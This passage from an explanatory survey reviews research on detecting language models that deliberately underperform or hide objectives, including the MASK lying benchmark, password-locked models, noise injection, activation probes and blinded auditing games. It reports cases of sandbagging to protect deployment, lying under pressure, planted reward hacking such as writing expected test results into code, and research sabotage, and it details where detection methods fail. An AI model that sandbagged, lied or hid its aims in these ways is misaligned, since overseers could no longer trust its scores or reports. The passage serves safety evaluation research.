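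They also question what a confession of scheming would prove. A language model can play a schemer without being one, as an actor can play a gangster. If a prompt describes an AI system that has reasons to hide its ability, a model may write the thoughts that such a character would have. This objection is weaker when the model acts on what it writes. Editing the grid-world model's written reasoning changed its actions far more than editing its hidden representations did, so in that case the text partly determined the actions.

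Developers can't count on the chain of thought staying informative. *Propensities Please* warns that chain-of-thought faithfulness can decline during reinforcement learning and with new model designs, citing OpenAI's 2026 system card (safety documentation) for GPT-6 Astra among other sources.

Developers could also train a model to confess. After each answer, the model would report any way it had fallen short, and a separate reward would depend only on the report's accuracy. A grader can check some reports, such as one that says a program copied the expected answers, but it cannot directly check whether a wrong chemistry answer was deliberate. The model would then earn its reward by matching the grader's opinion. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training on behaviour is guaranteed to avoid this problem. A reward-seeking model would learn to confess to whatever the grader was likely to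 suspect.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates lying from error by comparing what a model says in one setting with what it says in another. It counts a model as inaccurate if its belief is false, and as lying if it states something that contradicts its belief in order to make someone accept the statement as true.

To find the belief, they ask about a fact three times in neutral terms, and treat the model as having no belief if its answers are inconsistent. Yes-or-no facts get two indirect questions as well. A separate prompt puts the model under pressure to say something false, for example in a press statement. Applied to the chemistry question, where B is correct, their definitions give these results:

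| Answer to neutral questions | Answer under pressure | Belief | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | Accurate | Honest |
| B | C | Accurate | Lie |
| C | C | Inaccurate | Honest |
| C | B | Inaccurate | Lie |

In the last row, the model lies even though what it says is true. A test that graded only final answers would give this model full credit and fail the honest model above it.

Early in 2025, Ren and colleagues applied this to 30 models with 1,500 examples. Grok 2 lied in 63% of them, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The more lasting result is that models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. This suggests that a falling error rate on a test like TruthfulQA doesn't mean a model has stopped saying things it believes to be false.

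When Ren and colleagues asked models afterwards whether they had lied, the models' answers agreed with the benchmark's classification, which supports it. But Summerfield and colleagues' objection applies here too, because a model that writes a false press statement may be doing what the prompt asked. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the benchmark's scenarios and did not check for it separately.

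The method assumes that a model says what it believes when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. That is reasonable for facts like the US poverty rate, which Ren and colleagues ask about, but doubtful for a model that conceals dangerous knowledge. Such a model could answer C both to the neutral questions and under pressure, and the benchmark would record an honest mistake. The benchmark also leaves out lies of omission, so it cannot flag the doctor's summaries, which omit the six-month limit even though every sentence in them may be true.

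## Retraining, disturbing and reading the network

If a model gives the same wrong chemistry answer under every prompt, more prompting won't show whether the network encodes the right one. A tester with access to the network can train the model a little further, add random noise to its weights or read its activations. These methods provide evidence beyond the original model's responses to prompts, though interpreting it still requires an assumption.

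### Recovering a skill with a few examples

A model needs a lot of text to learn chemistry. If its answers go from poor to good after training on five examples, it probably didn't learn the chemistry from them. Testers therefore treat rapid improvement as a sign that the model already had the skill.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested how well such training recovers skills they knew a model had. Their password-locked models gave strong answers with the password and imitated a much weaker model without it. For coding, the locked model had 7 billion parameters and the weaker one had 1 billion. They then tried to restore the strong answers without the password.

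On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a long answer gives the model more information and is harder to memorise than a single letter.

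Training on one subject often restored others. Models trained on 512 demonstrations from a single subject usually did as well as those trained on 512 drawn from all the subjects, and this held between coding and mathematics. Coding examples contain very little of the mathematics in a competition problem, so a gain in mathematics after training on coding is stronger evidence that the model already had the skill than a gain in coding would be. The training was much less effective when the examples came from a subject the researchers had never locked.

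The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, they ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their performance with the password, however many examples they saw. A tester who wants to measure a skill beyond that of any available expert would have the same problem, because nobody could write good enough demonstrations.

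Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to score answers. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64. If 10% of its answers are right, that gives it about 64 right answers, but if only one in a thousand is right, it gets fewer than one on average and nearly everything it trains on is wrong. The method recovered most of the performance on coding but did worse on mathematics, where the weak model being imitated was very poor.

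Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models, including worked examples in the prompt, training the model not to refuse, and training on demonstrations. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective in this comparison.

Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that came to hold back without such training. Greenblatt and colleagues had just trained the locked models to give strong answers, so those answers are recent and prominent. In a small test with artificial functions, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

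### One demonstration, from 35% to 70%

Suppose a model gets 70 of 200 chemistry questions right, and 140 right after a tester trains it on one worked answer. Was the chemistry knowledge already in the model before this training?

This would be new learning only if the worked answer contained something that the model lacked and that the 70 additional questions required. For example, the demonstration might convert a temperature to kelvin, a step the model had been leaving out everywhere. The model would still need to know the rest of the chemistry in those questions. If the 70 questions depend on 70 unrelated facts, one worked answer can't have supplied them. A tester can start by checking whether the newly solved questions have anything in common with the demonstration.

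The most direct control is to train a second model on the same demonstration. The second model should also start at 35%, and the tester should have good reason to think it lacks the chemistry, for instance because its developers left chemistry out of its training data. If this model also reaches 70%, the demonstration can teach what the test requires. If it stays near 35%, the first model probably had the skill already. This comparison assumes the two models learn equally fast from one example, which is doubtful if one is much smaller.

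Another control is to train a fresh copy of the first model on a demonstration in the same format but with wrong chemistry. If the score still rises to 70%, the model can't have learned the chemistry from the demonstration. It may have learned only that the grader accepts a single letter but not a full sentence. If the score doesn't rise, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have learned from the demonstration to keep giving wrong answers.

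Greenblatt and colleagues ran a version of this check by training their locked models on the weak model's answers. To their surprise, this slightly improved correctness on two of the four tasks. The improvement was small compared with the effect of good demonstrations, but it shows that some of a gain can come from the training itself. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning without outside labels matched or exceeded fine-tuning with human supervision on a variety of tasks, so correct labels are not always the source of an improvement.

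Even if the controls show that the model had the skill, they don't show why it wasn't using it. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which some models gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated. Such a model might be imitating the conversations in its training data, without trying to hide what it can do.

### Measuring what training added

Testers can also measure how much a model absorbs from its training examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, do this by recording how surprised the model is by each answer just before it trains on that answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability $p$, its surprise in bits is $-\log_2 p$. The excess description length is

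$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the surprise at example $i$ and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the trained model's average surprise on new questions.

Suppose two models each give the right chemistry answer a probability of 0.35 at first and 0.70 after 100 examples. Their surprise falls from 1.51 bits per question to 0.51. The first model improves fully after one example, so its excess over the final surprise is 1 bit on that example and zero on the other 99. The second improves by equal steps, and its excess adds up to about 50 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second needed far more information from the examples.

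If the training answers are random, the excess is close to zero, because memorising them doesn't help the model with new questions. Donoway and colleagues also point out that learning the answer format causes a separate early improvement, which a tester could mistake for a recovered skill.

A small total doesn't prove that the model already knew everything it needed because, as Donoway and colleagues explain, one example can remove a lot of uncertainty about the rule behind the data. If a code shifts every letter of the alphabet by the same amount, the pair "cat" and "dbu" is enough to identify the shift out of 25 possibilities. A model that could already shift letters lacked only the key, so this one pair would teach it to decode any message in the code.

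### A definition of latent capability

Jang and colleagues define a latent capability in two ways, either of which is sufficient. The model may succeed with reasonable probability on a prompt that means nearly the same as the one it fails on. Alternatively, a nearby model may succeed on the original prompts, where "nearby" means that its weights $\theta'$ are within some small distance $\delta$ of the original weights $\theta$:

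$$\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert<\delta$$

The first condition depends only on the policy, while the second concerns a change that no prompt can make. If a model answered the chemistry question correctly only after a small change to its weights, it would meet only the second condition.

Both conditions leave something to the tester's judgement. A rewritten prompt might supply the skill instead of revealing it. In Greenblatt and colleagues' example of translating French words, it is reasonable to ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary supplies the answers. When changing the weights, the tester has to choose $\delta$. In a model with 7 billion weights, changing every weight by 0.001 moves the model a distance of about 84, and so does changing a single weight by 84. Jang and colleagues call their conditions possible heuristics and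 invite improvements.

Retraining can also fail to reveal a skill that meets this definition. Researchers have built models in which reinforcement learning failed to elicit a skill, but supervised training on examples quickly recovered it. So a tester who has tried only reinforcement learning can't conclude much from an unchanged score.

### Adding noise to the weights

Random noise is a cruder way to change the weights, and it requires no examples of good answers. Training has adjusted an honest model's weights to produce its best answers, so a random change should usually make its answers worse. A model that holds back needs the same skill plus some way of suppressing it. If the suppression breaks more easily than the skill, a little noise can raise the score.

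Suppose a model could get 90% of questions right but holds back to 40%. Noise lowers its skill to 80% and stops the suppression on half of the questions. The expected score is then

$$0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.8=0.60$$

With more noise, the skill collapses too and the score falls again.

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice and colleagues tested this by adding independent random numbers to the weights and increasing the noise in a hundred small steps. They repeated the process with five different sets of random numbers. For each model they calculated an improvement ratio, the best score at any level of noise divided by the score without noise. These are some of the results:

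| Model and test | Why it underperformed | Ratio when performing normally | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Told to | 1.074 | 1.178 |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | Told to | 1.055 | 1.521 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Told to | 1.028 | 10.286 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, school mathematics | Password lock | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | Note about deployment | 1.075 | 1.515 |

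The underperforming version had the higher ratio in every pairing they tested. A simple classifier that used only this ratio was right about 96% of the time on models it had not seen.

The ratios exaggerate some of the differences. A score can't exceed 100%, so Phi-3-medium, with a ratio of 10.286, must have started below 10% on the science questions. Most of these have four options, so noise that made the model guess at random would have raised its score to about 25%, a ratio of at least 2.5, without revealing any knowledge of science. The mathematics results are better evidence because a random guess is almost never the right answer to a word problem.

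The low ratios are harder to interpret. Llama-3-8B had a ratio of 1.178 when it underperformed on hazardous knowledge, but 1.143 when it was performing normally on mathematics. Taking the best of several hundred scores also favours lucky ones. Tice and colleagues argue that the rise in a sandbagging model is distinctive enough to recognise without an honest model for comparison, but a tester who saw a ratio of 1.15 would struggle to tell whether the model was sandbagging.

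Mistral Large is the most realistic case. Its instructions encouraged it to do its best, but while looking through files it found a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well in mathematics. It scored 66.6% on 30 problems, and two of the noisy versions scored 100%. Luck is unlikely to explain the perfect scores, since a model with a two-thirds chance on each problem would solve all 30 about five times in a million.

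However, the tester would not have needed noise to detect this case, because without noise the model wrote in its reasoning that it would give a wrong answer to protect its deployment. The two versions with perfect scores, which show that the model could do the mathematics, didn't mention the incentive. Noise may have broken the step that turned the incentive into a wrong answer, or made the model overlook the note.

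A rise in the score is weaker evidence of an aim. If a model knew the chemistry but had a fault that shifted its chosen letters, noise might disrupt the fault before the knowledge, and the score would rise as it does for a sandbagger. Tice and colleagues assume that such cases are exceedingly rare. That seems reasonable for ordinary models, but it is still an assumption about how models fail.

Later studies give the method some support. Jang and colleagues found that they could use noise to detect the models they had built to resist training. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, cite a replication by Fabien Roger, but he also co-wrote the noise paper. In all of these studies, the researchers knew which models were underperforming, an advantage that the investigators in Taylor and colleagues' auditing games did not have.

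Tice and colleagues warn that noise may work less well on harder tasks, where the skill is more fragile. If a program takes 100 steps and noise leaves each step with a 99% chance of being right, the program works only 37% of the time. The score might then fall even if the noise had completely removed the suppression. An unchanged or lower score therefore can't show that a model isn't sandbagging.

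### Probes and what they detect

A researcher can also look for information in a network's activations without changing the network. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The researcher sets the weights using examples with known labels. If the probe also works on new examples, the activations contain information related to the labels.

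*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model organism trained to conceal a secret word. Methods that examined the network could reliably extract the word, but none came close to perfect accuracy. The secret was a single token, and according to the paper, longer secrets, abstract ideas and hidden objectives are likely to be harder to find.

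Researchers train deception probes on activations from honest and deceptive answers. If all the honest answers are true and all the deceptive ones are false, the probe may learn to separate true from false and then flag every capability error as a lie. The honest answers should therefore include sincere mistakes, but to label those, the researcher must already know when a model is mistaken and when it is lying. Researchers often get the labels by telling a model to lie, in which case the probe may instead detect that the model is following an instruction or playing a part.

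Nguyen and colleagues trained probes for evaluation awareness on Llama-3.3-70B. They averaged the activations separately for test prompts and for prompts from ordinary use, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction of their probe. Their main probe scored a test prompt higher than an ordinary prompt about 82% of the time, compared with 58% when they scored prompts by length alone and 60% when they counted special characters. The comparison slightly favours the probe, because the researchers had picked the best of the network's 80 layers using the same prompts.

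The probe classified 94% of the prompts in one sandbagging test as test-like, and all of those in a test about insider trading. If the model uses this information, it could behave differently in the tests meant to catch deception. But a model can recognise a test and still do its best. Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that the probe tended to score scripted conversations with deceptive actions as more test-like than honest ones. Deception and evaluation may therefore be hard to separate in the activations, perhaps because stories about deceptive AI systems often involve tests.

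To find out whether the model used this signal, they added the probe's direction to the model's activations or subtracted it. They had told the model to underperform on four-option questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. These changes to the activations recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about being deployed to the prompt recovered 83%. The probe could detect information about testing, but that information, at least along this direction, had little effect on the sandbagging.

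Nguyen and colleagues had more success with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate patterns. The best feature recovered 25% of the lost accuracy, and one for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%. The researchers call this partial recovery, but the emoticon feature raised accuracy from 15.6% to 25.0%, which is what guessing would achieve, and the best feature raised it to about 26%. These changes may only have stopped the model from avoiding right answers, without helping it to give them.

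### Checking moves against the model's own map

A model can act sensibly on a false belief, so a probe for beliefs could help explain its mistakes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried this with GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid described in text, moving one square at a time. Since the researchers knew the shortest route, they could identify every wrong move.

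They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations before it began to reason. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe identified only 39% of the squares correctly, compared with 76% for a small neural network. The reconstructed maps were blurred. The goal and the model's position were usually close to the right squares, but the walls were often wrong.

On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been correct if the reconstructed map had been accurate. On this reading, the model was heading for the goal but was mistaken about where things were. For example, if it aims for the correct square but its map puts that square too far to the left, moving left is a capability error.

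Part of that percentage is due to chance. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the model closer to the goal, so many wrong moves would look right even on a map with the goal in a random place. In the densest mazes, where fewer moves are right, the figure was 37.4%. The reconstructed map also predicted the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real grid did. Arghal and colleagues improved the match by allowing for several possible positions of the model and the goal, but a move is also more likely to fit when more positions are allowed.

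Some wrong moves look more like the result of a different aim. In one set of grids, Arghal and colleagues added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It may have briefly been aiming for the key, or it may have wrongly believed that the key would help it reach the goal. A map of the grid can't show which explanation is right, because the key is in the same place either way.

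To change the model's moves by replacing activations, the researchers had to replace them in every layer at once. Changing a single layer at the positions where they had read the map had no useful effect. As in the earlier grid-world study, they could easily read the information but had difficulty using it to control the model. The reconstructed map may be the belief that guides the moves, or a by-product of that belief.

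### Knowledge the model can't get out

A probe can also pick out correct answers that a model doesn't give. This happens even in ordinary models, on questions where hiding the answer would serve no apparent purpose, so it isn't enough to show that a model is hiding answers.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it had not appeared. They then used a linear probe to score every answer from the model's activations as it read the question and answer together.

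They define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The scores can come from the probe or from the model's own probabilities. In one example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability that the model writes it | Probe's score |
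|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.002 |

The probe correctly ranks all eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, while the model's probabilities correctly rank only three. The answer "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples.

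A single example could be luck, since a random ordering would put both correct answers first one time in 15. But the probe beat every measure based on the model's outputs for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average advantage was 40%, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

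To guard against the probe learning the facts itself, Gekhman and colleagues trained it on separate questions, mostly ones the models could answer, so it would have had to learn what correct answers look like in general. They also compared answers to the same question, which made it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising when the model was unsure. The probe might still have detected which answers sounded plausible, but the models' own probabilities should capture much of that too.

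Nobody had told these models to hide who makes a bus, and they had no obvious reason to. That is a normative assumption, but few people would dispute it. The more natural explanation is that the text "B58" makes "BMW" so likely that the model gives it instead of the answer it could otherwise recognise. This is a capability error in which the model fails to recall something it knows. Finding an answer in the network with a probe therefore doesn't prove that the model chose to withhold it.

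Larger models have the same difficulty. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without looking at the models' activations. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that came before it in the article, and as known only if the model could also usually answer four questions about it. Two of these questions reversed the direction of the fact. For example, instead of asking where Oasis played its first gig, they asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

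GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without written reasoning, they still couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them.

The definitions create part of this gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A model that passed each test independently 90% of the time would appear to encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%. Independent failures would be spread evenly, but the actual failures were more common for obscure facts and for reverse questions. The models did as well on reverse questions as on direct ones when given answer options, so they could recognise answers that they couldn't produce.

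Letting the models reason first recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't directly know. A tester who saw a similar improvement on questions about dangerous chemistry might think the model had been deliberately underperforming, when it had only needed to reason before it could recall the facts.

The tester could check this by running the same comparison on harmless questions. Suppose a probe finds the right answer to 40% of the chemistry questions the model gets wrong, but to only 10% of the questions it gets wrong about buses and record labels. Something else would have to explain the difference, and one possibility is that the model holds back on dangerous subjects. The harmless facts would have to be about as obscure as the chemistry, because otherwise the difference could come only from how well the model recalls each subject.

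## Blinded tests with known answers

Each method above ends in a judgement about why a model did badly, and with an ordinary model nobody can check that judgement. In an auditing game, one team trains a set of models and knows which of them deliberately underperform or have an objective the team planted. A second team has to work this out without being told. The second team still needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, but comparing its findings with the known answers shows whether those assumptions lead to correct conclusions. This is the closest practical check on whether people can tell a model's objective from its capability errors.

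### The sandbagging game

Taylor and colleagues published such a game in December 2025. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose five tests. The tests covered common-sense reasoning, coding, graduate-level science, tic-tac-toe, and security puzzles in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden string.

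Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked, and each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given its password. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign, and none was allowed to score more than five points below the model it was made from. The red team could also give any model odd habits to provoke false alarms. Baobab and Oak overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched to Chinese, Greek or Arabic while reasoning.

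The blue team, also three or four people, were given the models' weights and test transcripts, along with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model they knew to be honest. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and use deception probes. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They received no feedback between phases. To win, they had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each benign model was, with evidence that a referee could follow.

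| Model | Truth | Confidence in sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Holds back on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Holds back on the security puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Their one correct verdict in that phase, on Oak, was partly luck, because they were 92% confident that Oak was holding back on the reasoning test, where the red team had not trained it to, and 75% confident that it was holding back on the security puzzles, which it was.

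These results don't give a reliable error rate. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues also suspect that the investigators exaggerated their confidence, because the rules for winning rewarded high confidence.

### What misled the investigators

Reading transcripts had worked in a trial game with simpler models. The red team had trained one sandbagger in that game on mistakes written for that purpose, and its errors looked deliberate. It rounded to one decimal place when the task asked for two, and dropped the last row of a table for no reason. The sandbaggers in the final game had learned from a weaker model's real mistakes, so their errors looked natural. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included four chairs and five trombones, Cedar wrote out eight numbered entries, noted that chairs are not instruments,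 and answered 8. With its password, it counted each trombone and gave the correct answer, 11.

Meanwhile, honest errors looked like sabotage. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab for sandbagging on the science test because Baobab had written that 33.9 − 105.7 = 33.9. It also flagged Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% as suspiciously close to half. The blue team became 90% confident that Baobab was holding back on this test. But in the red team's measurements, Baobab scored 55% on it, compared with 42% for the model it was made from.

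The investigators relied most on changing the prompt. They tried 16 additions, including a prayer and several psalms. They reasoned that irrelevant text shouldn't help an honest model, so any improvement would be suspicious. But benign models improved too, and Yew and the honest reference model gained more than Cedar. When Taylor and colleagues analysed the results after the game, they found no significant difference between the tests on which a model was sandbagging and the rest. Prompting became informative only when they compared each model with the original from which the red team had made it, and a real tester seldom has a trusted original of similar ability.

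Maple's tic-tac-toe results led the blue team to a false alarm. Maple won or drew only 5% of its games, while the much smaller reference model won or drew 97%. When the team put an example of a successful game in the prompt, Maple rose to 48%, which they took as strong evidence of sandbagging. But the opponent always answered the same moves the same way, so a model could win by copying the example. The example also showed Maple how to format its moves. The model Maple was made from had done about as badly, at 4%.

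Deception probes gave the best evidence in the first phase, since they scored Cedar as deceptive on many tests. The investigators didn't trust the probes enough to act on this evidence, because the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and the investigators had no clean way to correct for that. Telling Oak to sandbag didn't raise its probe score, so they rightly ignored that probe.

### Yew and the effect of expectations

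The red team made Yew by adding 300 layers to Llama-3.1-8B, the same model the investigators had as their honest reference. These layers pass their input on unchanged, so they didn't affect what the model computed, but they raised its size from 8 billion to 73 billion parameters and made it about three times as slow as a real 70-billion-parameter model. Yew scored 26% on the science test, about the same as guessing.

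Yew was doing all it could, but the blue team was 95% confident that it was sandbagging. They read its capability errors as intent because they expected more from a model of its apparent size, and they found it suspicious that Yew repeated commands that had already failed. Yet they knew that the reference model's failures were sincere, and that model is the same network without the padding.

Comparing the answers more closely would not have cleared Yew, because answers that nearly match a small model's could come from a small model made to look large, like Yew, or from a large model that has learned to imitate a small one, like Cedar. The theorem about behaviour applies almost literally here. Evidence from inside the network could have helped. If the investigators had compared each added layer's input with its output, they would have seen that those layers did nothing and had less reason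 to expect a high score.

### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

In the second phase, the blue team trained models on a single transcript of Anthropic's Claude Opus solving a task from the test. The team caught Cedar because it then improved on every test they tried, to above the level it reached with its password, and improved most where it had been holding back most.

They ran out of time before training any model on the security puzzles, so they missed Oak's sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on the puzzles after the game, its score rose from 28% to roughly 63%. Giving Oak its password had raised the score by only 13 points. The model that Oak was made from scored 56%, so training on the demonstration apparently undid the sandbagging, repaired some accidental damage from Oak's earlier training, and perhaps taught Oak something new.

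However, a single demonstration sometimes also helped benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. The honest reference model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning questions. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because they could replay the winning moves.

Suppose an honest model and a sandbagger both rise from 40% to 50% on a test of dangerous chemistry after one demonstration. A developer choosing safeguards can use 50% for both, but an investigator still can't tell which one had held back. Removing sandbagging only requires bringing every model up to its ability, while detecting it requires distinguishing deliberate from ordinary underperformance. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on demonstrations from the test itself when they measure dangerous abilities.

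That remedy could miss a model that sandbags selectively if the tester doesn't train it on the right task. Training on a science demonstration raised Cedar's score on the security puzzles by 17 points, but Oak, which held back on only one kind of task, gained almost nothing on the puzzles from training on other tests. Taylor and colleagues had the passwords, so they could confirm that they had recovered everything, but a tester with an ordinary model can't tell a full recovery from a partial one. A more strategic model might perform well whenever it recognises training and hold back elsewhere.

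Training a model to score higher doesn't show what objective it had when it scored lower. If it held back deliberately, the same objective could affect its work on tasks where nobody has trained it to do better, so detecting deliberate underperformance still matters.

Methods that used the network's internals did not clearly solve the problem after the game either. When Taylor and colleagues added noise to the weights, the best score averaged 9.4% above the starting score where a model was sandbagging and 3.8% above it where the model was performing normally. The difference was statistically significant, but too inconsistent to tell whether a model was sandbagging on a particular test. In models merely told to sandbag, noise had roughly doubled the score. Sparse autoencoders found suspicious features in both sandbaggers, but the strongest feature in the original Llama model on these tests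 was about refusing unethical requests, even though that model wasn't refusing anything.

### Searching for a planted aim

In an earlier game, in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its outputs are scored (reward hacking) and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

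This result is much better than the blue team's, but the task was different. An aim like reward hacking produces unusual behaviour that an investigator can find and describe, while a sandbagger may produce only ordinary wrong answers. Taylor and colleagues also note that their game, unlike the earlier one, included benign models designed to cause false alarms.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human players with an automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to examine. They made these models by planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, using two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. Some of the behaviours would be easy to mistake for capability errors, such as inventing citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety, agreeing with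 users who are wrong, and withholding information from people who might harm animals.

The investigator could always chat with the model and, in most conditions, could also use one extra tool. After each investigation, the investigator made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
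| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best conditions, another model wrote a varied set of prompts. Without that help, the same tools did no better than chat alone. Steering models towards honesty hurt the investigation because they often confessed to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to follow false leads. A confession obtained this way is poor evidence of a hidden objective.

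Finding a clue was also easier than interpreting it. One model passed impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder provided a relevant clue by identifying features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs with the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received stronger training against admitting the behaviour. Nobody knows which group a naturally occurring hidden objective would resemble. Every model had a planted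 behaviour and wrong guesses weren't penalised, so these figures don't show how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

A later study learned more about some of the same models by questioning models trained to imitate them. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained a copy of the original Llama model to imitate an AuditBench model's answers to ordinary chat questions. When the models were pressed directly, an average of 22% of the AuditBench models' answers disclosed the hidden behaviour, compared with 65% of the imitators' answers, with each imitator measured at the stage of training where its rate was highest. An automated investigator given three random answers and no list of possible behaviours identified at least the right topic 78% of the time for the imitators and 38% for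 the AuditBench models.

Prasanna and colleagues suggest that the imitators learned the behaviour faster than they learned to conceal it. To check that the training didn't create false confessions, they repeated it with a model that had no planted behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, these imitators confessed in at most 1.5% of answers. For the other two, self-promotion and seeking users' attachment, the figure was 16.5%, mostly because the question pressed the model to name some goal. The benefit largely disappeared when the imitator was a smaller Llama model with different starting weights, so the method may fail for a tester who has no earlier version of the suspect model.

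### Planted flaws and learned ones

Someone deliberately put the flaws in all these models, and it isn't obvious whether that makes them easier or harder to catch than a model that developed its own. Training had made Cedar and Oak hold back automatically, so they had no need to reason about whether to do so. A model that had to decide this for itself might reveal the plan in its chain of thought, but it might also resist the single demonstration that was enough to unlock Cedar. Taylor and colleagues consider both possibilities, and their models may be closer to a malicious developer's product than to an accident of training.

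The evidence is also narrow. Taylor and colleagues used ten models across both games, with one group of investigators at a time, and made both final sandbaggers from the same Llama model. Sheshadri and colleagues also based their main results on one original model. Small, targeted training like this can leave traces that are easier to find than those left by an objective that developed throughout training.

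The sandbagging game used only tests with clear answers. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) extends the approach to open-ended work, using ten new research questions from people at Redwood Research. One was whether telling a model to adopt another model's identity changes its behaviour. A red-team researcher produced honest and sabotaged runs, and each auditor examined the record of a single run without knowing which kind it was. The auditors struggled to catch the sabotage. There are many places to hide a bad decision in research, because a badly chosen comparison can just as easily be an honest mistake.

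### Developers' arguments from low scores

Developers have to make this judgement without a red team to tell them the answer. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) claims that Claude Opus 4 is unreliable on very complex tasks, is poor at deception on such tasks, and has no consistent dangerous goals. For each claim, the report examines whether deception could have distorted the evidence.

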